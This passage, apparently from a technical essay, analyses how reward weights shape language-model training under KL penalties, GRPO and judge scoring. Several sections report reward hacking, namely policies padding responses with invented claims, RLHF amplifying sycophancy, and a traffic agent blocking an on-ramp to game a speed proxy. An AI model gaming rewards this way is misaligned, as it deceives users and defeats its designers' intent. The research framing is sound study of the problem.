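Olaleye and colleagues observed this in training runs on school maths problems, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. Because a response could earn the format reward only if its answer was correct, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. At that correlation, the whitened weights are 2.94 on accuracy and −2.01 on format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

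Once the model began to stop using the format, the correlation fell below the threshold. But WAS-PO uses a running average of past correlations, so it kept applying the negative weight for longer.

The reversal is a side effect of whitening, and a plain sum with positive weights can't cause it. In tool calling with three or four rewards, the method raised the weighted training reward by nearly 4% over GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was no better with three rewards and lower with four. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving accuracy. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless its weight can't become negative.

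### How confident the judge is

When a language model scores responses against a rubric, its confidence becomes part of the weighting. Fan and colleagues ask a judge model whether a response satisfies a criterion and use the log of the ratio between its probabilities of answering yes and no as the score $D_k$. They split this score into three parts:

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

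Here $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really satisfies the criterion and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that don't satisfy it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the judge's remaining error. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the average score of responses that satisfy the criterion minus $a_k$. When the judge is more confident, the gain is larger and the criterion counts more.

With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. That gives a $v^2$ of 0.18 in Rozeboom's formula, twice the value for the hand-set weights in the sodium bicarbonate rubric. The comparison is rough because the gains come from many rubrics and small groups of responses, but it suggests that a judge's confidence can make the effective weights more unequal than a designer's labels do.

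Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, and it made the rankings worse. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.9% to 79.1% and from 37.0% to 22.0%.

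Rescaling divides each score by its gain, so the judge's errors end up larger on criteria with small gains. Suppose the typical error is 3 points on every criterion. Rescaling reduces it to 0.15 on a criterion with a gain of 20, but only to 1.5 on one with a gain of 2, which is larger than the rescaled difference of 1 between satisfying the criterion and not. A small gain can mean that the judge has trouble telling whether a response satisfies the criterion. In that case, the unequal weighting before rescaling is useful because it gives less weight to unreliable scores.

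Unequal gains can also cause errors, as when a response satisfies fewer criteria but happens to satisfy the ones with large gains. Mistral-7B's original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores without equalizing the gains. In each group, they find a typical low score and a typical high score, then move any score outside that range to the nearer end.

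They trained a model with each version of the reward, using equal written weights each time. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the limited ones.

They also compared different weights on about 520 groups of responses. The benchmark's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The learned weights came from a small network trained on labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of groups whose responses each set of weights put in exactly the right order.

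| Judge and type of score | Equal weights | Official weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B, limited | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, limited | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights did better than equal weights in four, worse in four and the same in two, even though the 3:1 weights define the correct order in this test and so should have an advantage. Most of the differences were five groups or fewer, which could easily be chance. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten, but they gained less than two points on the raw and limited scores. With equal weights, replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger judge raised the raw-score result by almost six points.

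### Two explanations for a flat result

The flat maximum is a property of effective weights. If a developer changes a written weight and the trained model stays the same, the effective weights may have moved slightly from their best values with little loss, or they may have hardly moved. Under GRPO, in the example with correctness and format, any two sets of positive weights give identical advantages in 93% of groups of four. A training run with a different format weight would then provide little evidence about how much format should count.

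The two explanations lead to different advice. If the maximum is flat, the developer can choose rough weights and move on. But if the written weight has little control over the effective one, other settings may still change the model a lot. In the experiments above, those settings included making the length reward conditional, using larger groups and limiting the judge's scores.

Before paying for more training runs, a developer can check this by computing the advantages for one batch of responses under both sets of weights and correlating them. This is the composite correlation, calculated after normalization. It would also help to record how often each reward varies within a group. If the advantages are almost the same, the developer needs to change the weight much more, or change how the reward is defined, to find out whether the criterion's influence matters.

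## How training turns a change of weights into a change of behaviour

The fourth premise of the argument is that similar rewards train similar policies. If training uses a KL penalty and continues until it reaches the best policy for its objective, a short calculation gives the size of the change in behaviour.

### The best policy for given weights

With the combined reward of a response $y$ written as $w \cdot r(y)$, the best policy from the first section is

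$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{w \cdot r(y)/\beta}}{Z_w},$$

where $Z_w$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy $q$, take the logarithm of $q(y)/\pi_w(y)$ and average it over $q$'s responses. Rearranging the result gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w \cdot r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z_w - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

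The left side is the training objective. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero for $q = \pi_w$ and positive for any other policy. So $\pi_w$ maximises the objective, and every other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_w$.

Now raise the weight on criterion $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. Each response's probability changes by a factor of about $1 + (r_j - \bar r_j)\,\delta/\beta$, where $\bar r_j$ is the policy's current average on that criterion. Responses that score above average on $j$ become more probable, and the average score on any criterion $i$ rises to the extent that those responses also score well on $i$:

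$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_i]}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is over the current policy's own responses to the prompt, so a change of weights has a large effect when $\beta$ is small and the scores of those responses vary widely. The change shifts the balance between criteria most when their scores don't rise and fall together. If two criteria's scores always rise and fall by the same amount, moving weight from one to the other has no effect.

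The formula can be misleading because $\beta$ also affects the covariance. A policy under strong pressure puts nearly all its probability on a few responses, and their scores may hardly vary. The four maths answers from the first section show both effects. Suppose the policy can write only these four, each starts with a probability of ¼, and correctness has a weight of 1. The table gives the percentage of the best policy's answers that are correct.

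| Weight on brevity | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 1 | 66 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 2 | 58 | 88 | over 99 |
| 2.4 | 54 | 60 | 98 |
| 2.6 | 52 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | under 1 |

When β is 1, every increase in the weight reduces correctness. When β is 0.01, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 has no visible effect, but raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 replaces nearly all the correct answers with wrong ones, even though the composite rewards at those two weights have a correlation of 0.998.

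*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes the same unevenness when designers train several models to offer a range of trade-offs. Evenly spaced weights tend to produce models that bunch on some parts of the Pareto frontier and leave other parts nearly empty. Their method estimates how far along the frontier each weight leads, then picks weights that space the models evenly. They also show that with a KL penalty, the best policy is unique and never jumps as the weight changes. The β = 0.01 column is consistent with this, since the switch happens over a narrow range of weights rather than at a single point.

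A change of weights can also affect traits that the reward doesn't include. For any score $g$, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training changes its average by exactly

$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{R/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]},$$

where $R$ is the combined reward and both averages are over the starting policy's responses. Under weak pressure this is close to $\text{Cov}(g, R)/\beta$. If flattering answers tend to score higher on a helpfulness criterion, for example, raising the weight on helpfulness can make the model more flattering even though no criterion mentions flattery.

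### When the scores follow a normal distribution

The prediction finding carries over exactly to training if the scores of the starting policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariances $\Sigma$. Training multiplies this density by $e^{w \cdot r/\beta}$, which gives another normal density with the same covariances and a mean shifted by $\Sigma w/\beta$.

Let $v$ be the true weights, so that a response is really worth $v \cdot r$. Training with weights $w$ raises the average true value by $v^\top \Sigma w/\beta$. It also moves the policy away from its starting point by a KL divergence of

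$$K = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{2\beta^2}.$$

This is the divergence between the two distributions of scores. It is also the divergence between the policies, because responses with identical scores keep their relative probabilities, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves.

To compare weightings fairly, let each one move the policy by the same $K$. Solving for $\beta$ and substituting gives a true gain of

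$$\sqrt{2K}\; \frac{v^\top \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

With the true weights, the gain is $\sqrt{2K}$ times the standard deviation of the true value. The share of this gain that the wrong weights keep is

$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w \,\cdot\, v^\top \Sigma\, v}},$$

which is the composite correlation. If the true weights on two uncorrelated criteria are 3:1, training with equal weights keeps 89% of the attainable gain, the same figure as for prediction.

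The full equivalence doesn't seem to have been published, but its main parts have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy within a KL distance $K$ can exceed the gain achieved with the true weights. In its model, rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The smallest of these bounds is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

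The same assumptions also show how far apart two trained policies are. If one designer uses weights $a$, another uses $b$, and both use the same β, the KL divergence between their policies is

$$\frac{(a-b)^\top \Sigma\, (a-b)}{2\beta^2}.$$

The numerator is the increase in squared error that wrong weights cause in a forecast. In training, halving β quadruples the divergence between the policies. For scores that aren't normally distributed, *Steered Not Stirred* derives a matching approximation for weak pressure, with the variance of the difference between the two rewards in the numerator.

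### How much the normal case can support

The equivalence holds only if scores are normally distributed, their covariances stay fixed as the policy changes, and the rewards measure what the designer cares about.

The result still holds when covariances differ between prompts. If the limit $K$ applies to the average divergence over all prompts, the same algebra works with the average of the within-prompt covariances, not with correlations pooled across prompts.

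The assumption that covariances stay fixed is a bigger problem. It holds if the scores are normally distributed, but many real scores are pass-or-fail, and their variance shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to pass. In the table above, the same step in the weight is harmless in one row and decisive in another because the covariances change.

Some evidence suggests that a single reward behaves roughly as the normal case predicts. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true reward first rises like $\sqrt{K}$ and later levels off or falls. Aouad and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited data behind a learned reward. With $M$ human comparisons, the gain stops growing once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of $M$. This formula fitted the gains with an $R^2$ of 97–99% in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people's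 true preferences. These results concern one reward at a time and don't show that several criteria are jointly normal.

Without joint normality, a high composite correlation guarantees less as pressure increases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a bound for any two rewards whose correlation under the starting policy is $\rho$. Measure both in standard deviations, and suppose that training raises the reward it uses by $g$. The other reward then rises by at least

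$$\frac{g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho},$$

where $\chi^2$ is a measure of distance from the starting policy that grows much faster than KL divergence. Take a correlation of 0.98, and let the reward used in training follow a normal distribution while the true one need not. If training raises its own reward by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.75. After a rise of two standard deviations the guarantee drops to 0.55, and after three there is no guarantee of any gain. These are worst cases. In the normal case, the true gain would be 0.98 times the rise in the reward used in training.

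*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the error in a reward has heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty with almost no gain in true value.

### A stable total can hide a falling criterion

Even in the normal case, the equivalence covers only the total. Suppose that two standardized criteria have a correlation of −0.5 and should count equally, but the designer gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The average scores move in proportion to $\Sigma w$:

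$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 \\ -0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second criterion gets worse even though its weight is positive. Its own weight raises it by 0.3, but the weight on the first criterion lowers it by 0.35, because the two criteria tend to move in opposite directions. The composite correlation is still 0.82, so the policy keeps 82% of the gain available under the true weights.

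The table shows how each average changes, in standard deviations, for a KL distance of 2.

| Weights | Change in first criterion | Change in second criterion | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | +1.51 | +0.38 | 94% |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | +1.73 | 0 | 87% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | +1.81 | −0.16 | 82% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | +1.94 | −0.55 | 69% |
| 1 and 0 | +2.00 | −1.00 | 50% |

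Changing the weights from equal to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the total gain by only 6%, but it reduces the second criterion's improvement by 62%. With two standardized criteria that are negatively correlated, the one with the smaller weight declines when the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is below the absolute value of the correlation. Here that happens when the larger weight is more than twice the smaller. If all the criteria are positively correlated and have positive weights, none of them can decline when their scores are jointly normal.

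With more criteria, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves that a small training step improves a criterion if its covariance with the total is positive. The proof doesn't assume normality. Because the covariance depends on the current policy, its sign can flip during training, so a criterion can improve at first and then decline under the same weights. The result also holds for algorithms such as GRPO that clip large updates, if the clipping removes little enough of the update.

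The paper's experiments fit this account. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With a plain weighted sum of the three rewards, conciseness and clarity improved, but accuracy rose to a peak and then fell 15 percentage points to 36%. Their remedy, COVER, raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With COVER, accuracy fell 10 points from its peak, to 44%.

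The result depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods tested improved all three criteria, though the plain weighted sum still did not. The covariance law gives the direction of the next step from the current policy, so it can't predict which models will end up declining on a criterion. But it does give a developer something to monitor, and a log of the combined reward alone would not show the decline.

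### When the penalty almost disappears

As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest combined reward. A small change of weights then has no effect unless it changes which response ranks highest, in which case all the probability moves to the new one. McClelland studied this kind of choice of a single best option, in which the best option jumps from one point on the frontier to another.

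*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a small change of weights would reverse the ranking of two outputs. The first output has an acceptability of 0.9 and a score of 0.2 on a spurious feature that the reward mistakenly includes. The second has an acceptability of 0.4 and a score of 1.0 on that feature. With weights of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on the feature, the totals are 0.62 and 0.64, so the second output wins despite being less acceptable. With weights of 0.62 and 0.38, the totals would be about 0.634 and 0.628, and the first would win.

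How small β must be for this to happen depends on the starting policy. If the bad output starts out 100 times less probable than the good one, its advantage of 0.02 makes it the more probable of the two only when β falls below about 0.004. A developer could therefore test these weights at a β of 0.01, find nothing wrong, and get the bad output at a β of 0.001.

DeepSeek-R1's training used a β of 0.001 and regularly replaced the reference model, which further weakens the restraint from the KL penalty. If each stage between replacements reached its optimal policy, the exponentials from $n$ stages would multiply, giving the same result as a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/n$. Real training stops well short of that, and GRPO's normalization changes the scale of the rewards, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

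### The theorems and experiments of *The Policy Cliff*

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a general theory of these jumps for training without a penalty. If the best action is unique for a given reward and for all rewards close to it, the best policy changes continuously with the reward. For a model that chooses among a finite set of tokens, a small enough change in the reward therefore does not change the best policy at all.

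If several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action, and an optimal policy then shifts all its probability to it. Xu measures this jump by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A policy that had divided its probability equally among $m$ tied actions jumps by $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. Xu argues that ties are common in language-model training because a pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score.

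These theorems are about changes to the reward functions, and Xu's extension to several rewards keeps the weights fixed. Changing the weights also changes the combined reward, but in a more restricted way. If two tied responses have the same score on every criterion, no weights can separate them. If they tie only because the criterion on which they differ has a weight of zero, any positive weight breaks the tie, and increasing that weight changes nothing more until it begins to affect the other criteria. This fits the length experiment in the previous section, where cutting the weight on length to a quarter barely changed how well the model kept to the limit.

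Xu's example of a useful tie-breaker is Aggarwal and Welleck's length penalty, which deducts 0.0003 for each token a response is over or under its target length. The penalty probably does more than break ties, because a response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer.

A jump in behaviour also doesn't imply a jump in the combined reward. Xu's first result is that the best achievable value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the reward. At the tie between B and C in the maths example, both answers have a total of 2.5, so switching from the correct answer to the wrong one doesn't change the combined reward.

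Entropy regularization removes the jumps. It adds a bonus, with strength $\alpha$, for spreading probability over many actions. Xu proves that the policy then changes by a total variation distance of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

times the largest change in any reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. For a choice made in a single step, $\gamma$ is zero, and the same proof works for a KL penalty with β in place of α. Changing the weight on brevity from 2.4 to 2.6 changes no reward by more than 0.2, so at a β of 1 at most 10% of the probability can move. The actual figure is about 2.5%. At a β of 0.001, a change of 0.002 in the rewards is enough for the bound to allow a complete change of behaviour. Regularization this weak makes the policy continuous in theory but gives a designer little practical protection. Stronger regularization has a cost too, because the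 policy gives more probability to responses with lower rewards.

Xu also reports experiments with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The first model was trained on three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general tasks), each with its own reward model. A second model was trained on the same data with a slightly modified safety reward, and it performed very differently on several safety and human-values tests. A third was trained with the original rewards but without about 200 ambiguous safety prompts, and it also differed considerably from the first. The KL coefficient was 0.001 throughout.

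This is weak evidence about weights, because none of the runs changed a weight. Each prompt also had only one reward, so no response was scored by a weighted sum. Xu calls the change to the safety reward slight but doesn't report its size. Xu also doesn't report how much two runs with identical settings would differ, which matters because random noise in training commonly makes runs differ, as Xu notes elsewhere in the paper. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests. The experiments can't show how often a realistic change of weights would cross one of the cliffs that the theorems prove possible.

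### A flat training landscape is a different problem

Researchers who study training also use "flat" in a different sense. A training landscape is flat when the average reward barely rises whichever way the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Learning is slow in a flat landscape, whatever the reward weights are.

The usual cause is a reward that hardly varies among the policy's own responses. The covariance formula shows why: as the pressure $1/\beta$ increases, the average combined reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for gradient-based training. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

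$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds even if the reward ranks every pair of responses correctly.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. One was a stand-in for the true reward, and five were reward models trained on its judgements. They made the seventh by compressing the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping the ranking, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the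 policy's own responses. Seven rewards are too few for precise correlations, and the negative one partly reflects the compressed reward.

Variance also depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between language models. The best weights may differ too, since one model's responses may vary widely on a criterion while another's hardly vary.

The two kinds of flatness are easy to confuse in an experiment. If training is so slow that the policy barely moves, models trained with different weights will look alike because they all still resemble the starting model. The choice of weights can itself slow training. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, the total has a variance of 1 when all the weight is on one criterion, 0.37 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.25 with equal weights, because the two criteria partly cancel. An algorithm that uses the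 raw total would learn most slowly with equal weights. GRPO largely offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation.

A developer who compares weightings after the same number of steps may therefore be comparing different amounts of training. Comparing the models at the same KL distance from the starting policy, as in the normal case above, separates the effect of the weights from the effect of learning speed.

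## Criteria that are wrong or missing

So far, every criterion has measured something the designer wants, and only its weight has been in question. This relies on the fifth premise, that each criterion is relevant, points the right way and has accurate scores. Any of these conditions can fail in rewards for language models. A judge may give credit for confident errors, and users may like flattery. The designer may also forget a criterion.

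### Why training amplifies errors that forecasts tolerate

Suppose a university scores application essays with a program that overrates long words. Its forecasts are somewhat less accurate as a result, but the applicants wrote their essays without knowing about the program, so it overrates only those who happen to like long words. In training, however, the policy keeps writing new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, including those that score high because the criterion overrates them.

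Zhang and colleagues work out which errors matter most. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the flawed reward only shuffles these scores among the responses. If $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response whose flawed score is $u$, the best policy under a KL penalty has an average true reward of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

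The exponential gives nearly all the influence to responses that score near 1 under the flawed reward. Suppose one reward reverses the ranking within the worse half of the responses, and another reverses it within the better half. Both have a correlation of 0.75 with the true reward, so they would predict it equally well. The table gives the average true reward after training, compared with 0.5 before.

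| Reward used in training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Better half reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Reward errors on poor responses do almost no harm, because the model soon stops producing those responses during training. But when optimization pressure is high, errors on good responses cancel nearly all the benefit of training.

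Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and refine it by looking for differences between pairs of excellent responses. On medical prompts, a model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and one trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. But the score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

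### A flaw with no upper limit

A small model shows what the weight on a flawed criterion can and can't do. Suppose that a reward has two sound criteria, each with scores from 0 to 1 and a weight of 1. A third criterion, with weight $w$, is meant to reward detail, but its judge gives a point for every specific-sounding claim, including invented ones. Adding $x$ invented claims to a response earns $wx$ and costs at most 2 points on the sound criteria. The padded response therefore always wins once

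$$x > \frac{2}{w}.$$

With a weight of 1, it takes more than two invented claims to produce a net gain in reward. With a weight of 0.1 it takes more than 20, and with 0.01 more than 200. Without a KL penalty, the reward has no maximum at any positive weight, because enough invented claims always produce a net gain. Lowering the weight therefore increases the number of invented claims needed for the flaw to dominate, but doesn't prevent it from dominating.

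This describes where training leads if it runs long enough and the policy tries enough responses. With a very small weight, the takeover might not happen within any realistic run. The conclusion also depends on the lack of an upper limit. If a response has room for only ten invented claims and the first one already loses the full 2 points, the honest response still scores higher at any weight below 0.2. If invented claims don't change the scores on the sound criteria at all, they raise the combined reward at every positive weight, even with an upper limit.

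A limited score can also act like an unlimited one if the policy can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward $M$ but is followed by a long wait. If an intermediate goal also earns a reward, the policy can average $M/20$ by staying there, which is more than it would average by going on to the final goal.

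With a KL penalty, the weight decides how much damage the flaw does. Suppose that the number of invented claims in the starting policy's responses follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Leave out the sound criteria, since their limited scores can't change where the average becomes infinite. For any $w$ below $\beta$, the best policy then averages

$$\frac{1}{1 - w/\beta}$$

invented claims per response. For a β of 0.1, that gives:

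| Weight on the flawed criterion | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of invented claims | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.02 has little effect, but raising it from 0.08 to 0.09 doubles the number of invented claims. A designer who tested only small weights would see little change and could easily expect the same at larger ones. The effect of the weight also depends on the tail of the distribution. With a normal distribution, the average would rise in proportion to $w/\beta$, with no threshold, whereas with a tail heavier than the exponential, the penalty would fail at every positive weight, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

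Early stopping has a similar effect. In the normal case from the previous section, take one sound and one flawed criterion that are uncorrelated and have the same spread. Suppose the designer wants the first to rise and the second to fall by equal amounts, but mistakenly gives the second a positive weight $w$. Training that stops at a KL distance of 2 changes the true value by

$$\frac{2(1-w)}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

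standard deviations of the sound criterion. This is a gain of 2 if the flawed criterion has no weight, 0.89 at a weight of 0.5 and zero at equal weights. At a weight of 2, it is a loss of 0.89.

### When a criterion is missing

Leaving one of many criteria out of a weighted sum can ruin the result of optimization, even if it barely changes the totals. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this with a model that describes the world by attributes a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The reward includes only some of the attributes, and it can combine them in any way that increases with each one, including every weighted sum with positive weights.

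Their first theorem is that if optimization settles, every attribute the reward omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute further would free resources for one the reward includes. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any level. The conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

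The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system raises the first two equally while the other two fall equally, the total climbs to 20, with every attribute at 5, then drops to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

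Weights of 3:1 between revenue and engagement would give a final total of 12.6. Equal weights are the best choice here, but they still leave the person worse off than before. The loss is modest only because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero in this version. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an omitted attribute that can fall much further.

These results assume that optimization runs to completion and that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for the same resources. Response length is one such resource, since caveats take up words that could be used for something else. But a language model may be able to improve on one criterion without getting worse on another, and a KL penalty or early stopping keeps optimization from running to completion.

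Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant, which a KL penalty does only roughly, or repeatedly revising the reward to include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. They prove that revising the reward this way increases utility near the current state, provided that the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. A reward designer may therefore do better to revise the list of criteria during training than to look for one set of weights that will work throughout.

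### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can replace the true reward with a simpler one without any risk. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every pair of policies the same way or one of them is constant.

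A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, so each reward defines a direction in which policies improve. If two rewards' directions differ even slightly, some policy change improves one reward at the other's expense. Apart from special cases, a reward that weights its two components 1 and 1 is therefore hackable with respect to one that weights them 1 and 1.01. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

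A standard that almost every pair of weights fails doesn't help a designer identify dangerous changes, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. It is more useful when the policy must come from a finite list. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that counts them equally is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the third room is worth 3, equal weights fail because they favour cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5, over cleaning the third alone.

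The same test works for rubrics. The hand-set weights for the sodium bicarbonate prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* produce nearly the same totals as a plain count of the items satisfied, but the plain count fails the test. A response that satisfies the Optional item and two Important ones scores 3 on the plain count, while one that satisfies only the two Essential items scores 2. Under the hand-set weights, the first scores 1.7 and the second 2.0. A policy could exploit this difference if the Essential items were hard for it to satisfy.

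*Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict standard, under which a proxy only has to correlate positively with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true reward depends on commute times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated with ordinary drivers. But after training on speed, the automated cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so motorway traffic moved faster while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

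The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in this simulator and three other settings. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown decisions. In the glucose simulator, it puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. For the language model, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Setting | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty |
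|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

All four proxies correlated with the true reward at first, but training on any of them without a penalty made the policy worse. With the right penalty, each improved on the starting policy. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the type and strength of penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of what training on the true reward did. A penalty limits the damage from a missing criterion, but the policy still isn't trained to meet that criterion.

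### Over-optimizing several rewards at once

Early experiments on over-optimization used one reward at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies on imperfect copies of it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended this work to combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model by averaging several other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

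When the model was trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper calls the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. When the two rewards were combined, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, which the paper attributes to the correlation between the rewards. A designer who tests each reward separately can therefore choose the wrong stopping point.

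The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts, because different rewards stop being useful at different times. The paper's most successful method keeps the policy close to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point and stay there. It adjusts the weights during training, and a weight can become negative if its reward overshoots. This method scored higher than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting these proxy points 10% too high or too low reduced its performance. The experiment covers only one small model and two rewards, and finding the proxy points requires some access to the true objective.

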